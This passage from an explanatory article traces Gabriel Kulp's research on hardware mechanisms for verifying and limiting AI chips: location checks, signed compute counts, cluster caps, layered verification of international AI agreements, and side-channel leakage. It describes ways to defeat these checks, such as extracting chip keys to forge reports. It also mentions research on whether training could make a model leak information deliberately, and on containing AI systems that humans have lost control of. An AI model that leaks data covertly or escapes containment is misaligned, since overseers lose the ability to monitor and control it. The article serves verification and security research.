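In the last option, the chip reports its location when it comes online. A server in a known place can check the report by sending the chip a signed question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Someone could still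 cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and answering from another place, so the method also depends on the chip resisting attack. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

A location check shows where a chip is, while RAND's offline licensing rations a chip's work and its Fixed Set limits how many chips can train together. A location check could expose a smuggled chip that offline licensing would miss because the original buyer keeps passing on new licences. But it wouldn't flag a Chinese company renting chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the chips would be where they belonged. The act's requirement also adds a condition to exports, whereas RAND was looking for a way to remove one.

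The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America relays Foster's account, which no written record supports, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country a chip is in. NVIDIA would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

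Other critics disagree about whether the bill goes too far or not far enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, finds it too weak and too slow. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, but an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman therefore wants the visits to be random or at very short notice. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, worries about harm to the American chip industry. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government has denounced the planned curbs as a threat to global supply chains.

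By November 2026, Congress was considering adding the act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the NDAA. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval the plan needed. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban selling China chips at the level of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so by 5 December.

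Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. This requirement is much closer to offline licensing than anything in the Chip Security Act.

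## What has Kulp worked on since?

Kulp has gradually moved away from the question BIS asked. The 2024 paper was about restricting what a foreign buyer could do with a chip. In 2025 he co-wrote two papers mostly about checking how people use chips, and he now runs an organisation that works to protect AI data centres from sophisticated attackers.

### From limiting chips to checking on them

Aidan O'Gara, Kulp and Will Hodgkins contributed equally to a 2025 paper based on a workshop on HEMs, which researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy held in August 2024. Petrie is among the paper's seven other authors. In a footnote, Kulp distinguishes his views in the paper from RAND's.

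The paper covers four classes of mechanism. Two, offline licensing and limits on how many chips can work together, draw on Kulp's earlier work. The limits now include the Fixed Set and a more flexible alternative. The other two, location verification and verifiable training and inference, build on other researchers' proposals. By themselves, these two only produce evidence about a chip, and a regulator has to decide what to do with it.

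For verifiable training, a chip could count its operations and sign the total. An auditor would add up the chips' totals to learn how much computing went into a model. The auditor could also test the model inside a protected part of the chip, without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the test questions.

Signed counts are only useful if the auditor has all of them. Suppose a developer trains a model on 110,000 chips, each performing 10²¹ operations. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. If the developer hands over the counts from only 80,000 chips, every signature is genuine but the total is 8 × 10²⁵, under the threshold. This is why O'Gara and colleagues also want a way to verify the cluster's configuration, meaning which chips took part and how they were connected.

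The same class of mechanism can also limit a cluster's size. Besides the Fixed Set, the paper describes an "adjustable cap", under which each chip checks the identity of its neighbours and refuses to connect to more than a certain number. A regulator could raise or lower that number after the sale. This would make the cap less rigid than the Fixed Set, but an attacker could try to forge the instruction that raises it.

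Encrypting the traffic between chips might enforce either limit, since a chip without the right key couldn't exchange data with the others. Encryption would also help owners by making it harder for a thief to copy a model's weights from the cables. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its general connection to the computer, but would probably need more for its fast links to other chips.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an attack that makes any limit on cluster size look weaker than licensing. In the earlier illustration, unlocking 10,000 licensed chips at $20,000 each cost $200 million. To join forty pods of about 250 chips each, an attacker might need to break only one chip per pod and use it to pass the averaged gradients to the other pods. At the same price per chip, this would cost $800,000.

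Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be, but internet traffic takes indirect routes, so this limit is often too loose to be useful. A regulator can get a tighter estimate by assuming typical internet delays, but an owner with a private fibre line could then answer faster than expected and make the chip seem nearer than it is. The researchers suggest taking many measurements from many servers, or using satellites where a chip is close to a restricted country's border.

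They are cautious about the exemption that BIS had in mind. Governments might need extremely high confidence in HEMs before rolling back export controls, and would probably still want other defences. The researchers think it more feasible to use HEMs to avoid extending the controls to more countries. If smugglers were moving chips through a third country, for example, the United States could keep selling there as long as the chips reliably reported their location.

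### The parts such a chip would need

Most of the necessary components exist in some form but would need adapting. O'Gara and colleagues go through them one at a time.

| Component | Purpose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic module | Stores the secret key and signs statements | It signs false readings as readily as true ones |
| Trusted execution environment | Runs a program in isolation from the rest of the chip | Existing versions do not withstand an owner with physical access |
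| Secure meter | Counts operations or data | Users can reset the counters on today's chips |
| Monotonic counter | Keeps a count that can only rise, even without power | Frequent updates wear out the memory |
| Secure memory | Stores keys and licences without power | It needs stricter protection than ordinary chip memory |
| Real-time clock | Lets a licence expire on a certain date | An attacker may slow it by changing the temperature or power supply |
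| Tamper-detecting enclosure | Notices a break-in and erases secrets | It must let out the heat from a chip that draws hundreds of watts |
| Battery | Keeps the sensors running in transit | An attacker may remove or drain it |

The clock would stop owners from saving up licences, a problem in Petrie's firmware design. The battery might be avoidable. In one approach, the chip derives an encryption key from tiny manufacturing variations in its own enclosure. Drilling into the enclosure changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer derive the key, even if the power was off during the attack.

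Reliability could be as hard to achieve as security. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 false alarms a day. The owner would lose that many chips daily if each alarm erased the key that a chip needs to start. Researchers have tested most protections of this kind on smartcards and other low-power devices, and don't yet know how well they work on AI chips. Testing them on AI chips may also be difficult without the chipmakers' help.

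The paper gives much more attention to privacy than BIS's request did. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let government agencies listen to encrypted phone calls. It failed to catch on, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because of technical weaknesses. O'Gara and colleagues expect people to be as suspicious of monitoring in AI chips. They suggest publishing the designs, requiring several countries to approve any update, and having chips enforce rules themselves so that they send less data to a regulator. The original Fixed Set does well by that last standard, because a pod can enforce its limit without reporting anything about its owner's work.

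### Six ways to check an agreement

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues ask how rival countries could check that each was following agreed rules on AI. One such rule might require developers to test whether their most powerful models could help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing them widely. Inspectors would have to confirm the testing without stealing the models.

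Kulp is the second of five authors. Mauricio Baker wrote most of the paper, and Kulp worked mainly on the hardware mechanisms and how to implement them securely. According to the paper, being named as an author doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with every claim in it, so Kulp may not share all of its conclusions.

They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A country would declare its large data centres and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that the known data centres aren't doing anything else, and that there are no hidden ones. A country that wants to break the rules will try to get past the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data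 centre.

The authors propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they run | Attackers may break the features, and many flaws are permanent |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Full coverage requires redesigning hardware around the chips |
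| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signals, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

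Kulp's 2024 proposals belong to the first layer, and Baker and colleagues describe serious problems with it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. One of the 18 experts they interviewed said that researchers had broken every dedicated hardware security module they obtained. Chip companies rarely pay leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and they have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security. The United States and China would also each suspect the other's designers and factories of hiding flaws on purpose.

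Flaws in the AI chips themselves would be expensive to correct. The paper estimates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Off-chip devices can have flaws too, but a country could replace a faulty power meter and keep the AI chip. These devices can also be simple and slow, which would make an AI chip hard to sell.

Several layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers would miss a violation 40 per cent of the time, and the failures were unrelated, all three would miss it about 6 per cent of the time. Combining hardware with people makes unrelated failures more plausible, because a flaw in a chip doesn't stop an employee from talking. Breaking the chips also takes people, any of whom might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. The authors warn that this protection will weaken if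 AI systems take over more of the engineering.

The layer of analogue sensors could let inspectors check a data centre's work without trusting its AI chips. Inspectors pick random stretches of a declared training run, repeat them on computers that both sides have secured, and compare the results. They then use power readings to estimate the data centre's total computing and look for work that the declarations don't explain. If their estimate for a data centre of 100,000 chips could be off by 5 per cent, the owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips. That is still a large-scale project under the paper's definition, so the margin of error would have to be very small for the biggest data centres.

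The scheme also includes offline licensing, to make hidden data centres useless. But a country that issued licences for a rival's chips could shut them down in a dispute, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties approve any enforcement. They also describe a version in which a country licenses its own chips through a few known machines while inspectors watch the requests. The inspectors would know which chips had licences but could not refuse a licence. This version keeps most of the mechanism from the 2024 paper but removes its original purpose, which was control over other people's chips.

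The whistleblower and interview programmes could start with little preparation. The technical layers need much more work, and the authors expect that countries could evade them until that work is done. It includes developing software that can identify what a chip is running even when its owner tries to disguise it, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Network taps, sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures also need to be designed or adapted. Tests for fake training records need the same work, since a developer might invent results that pass a check that reruns only part of the training.

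As of early 2025, most of these problems were receiving little or no attention. The authors recommend running pilot projects, then having the best available experts attack the designs, and only then starting mass production. They mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in 2025, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

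They return briefly to exports, arguing that if the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. BIS raised the same bargain in 2023, but this version depends on inspectors and outside devices as well as the chip.

### What a chip gives away

Kulp supervises research at MATS, a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, on side channels such as power readings, which can help spies as well as inspectors. Kulp's mentor profile describes a project to demonstrate unexpected ways that information can leave a GPU, especially users' prompts and the model's responses and weights. Participants can also work on countermeasures. Another aim is to find out whether training could make a model leak information deliberately.

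The weights matter because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. Prompts and responses can contain medical details or company secrets. Encryption protects this information in storage and in transit, but doesn't by itself hide the physical signals a chip gives off while processing it.

Small secrets are the easiest to lose this way. At 1 kilobyte a second, the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than four years to leak, while a long paragraph typed by a user would take about a second. The secret key that a chip uses to sign statements is even smaller. For a HEM, this key may be the most damaging secret to lose, because an attacker who had it could forge the chip's reports.

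There is already evidence that the danger to weights is real on some hardware. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) showed that edge GPUs, which run models inside products instead of in data centres, leak the weights of neural networks. An attacker can buy such a product and examine it. Most people can't get near a GPU in a guarded data centre, but a state that has imported AI chips can examine them as closely as it likes.

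MATS's programme for late 2026 lists a very similar project, without naming a mentor, that also covers network switches, power supplies and cooling equipment. The project is meant to support international verification, protect weights and users' text from hostile states, and contain AI systems that humans have lost control of. The verification goal connects it to the work with Baker, because a signal that lets a spy steal information may also let an inspector confirm what a data centre is doing.

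### From RAND to Intelligence Security Laboratories

Kulp was already involved in work on protecting AI models while at RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, thanks him among the people who helped with its editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.

According to a December 2025 version of MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, he was still a RAND fellow and was starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing equipment. Kulp wrote that a new nonprofit spun out of RAND was supporting the side-channel project because RAND's purchasing system was poorly suited to more physical work. He expected to keep his RAND affiliation.

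By November 2026, MATS listed Kulp as a former RAND fellow and the executive director of Intelligence Security Laboratories (ISL), which is probably the nonprofit he had described without naming it. ISL focuses on securing the most sensitive AI data centres against the most sophisticated current and future threats. According to F4 Fund's listing, ISL is a charity in Washington, DC, that relies on philanthropic funding and takes an approach "closer to avionics or reactor control than enterprise software".

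The comparison is with systems whose engineers plan for parts to fail. A reactor's controls, for example, must shut the reactor down safely when a sensor breaks, whereas office software can often keep running with a known flaw until someone fixes it. A data centre built on the same principle as the reactor might cut its outside connections if a monitoring device stopped working. Neither MATS nor F4 Fund mentions any published results from ISL, so there is no way yet to judge how well the approach works for AI. Kulp doesn't say in either version of the profile whether he still thinks HEMs could justify an export exemption.
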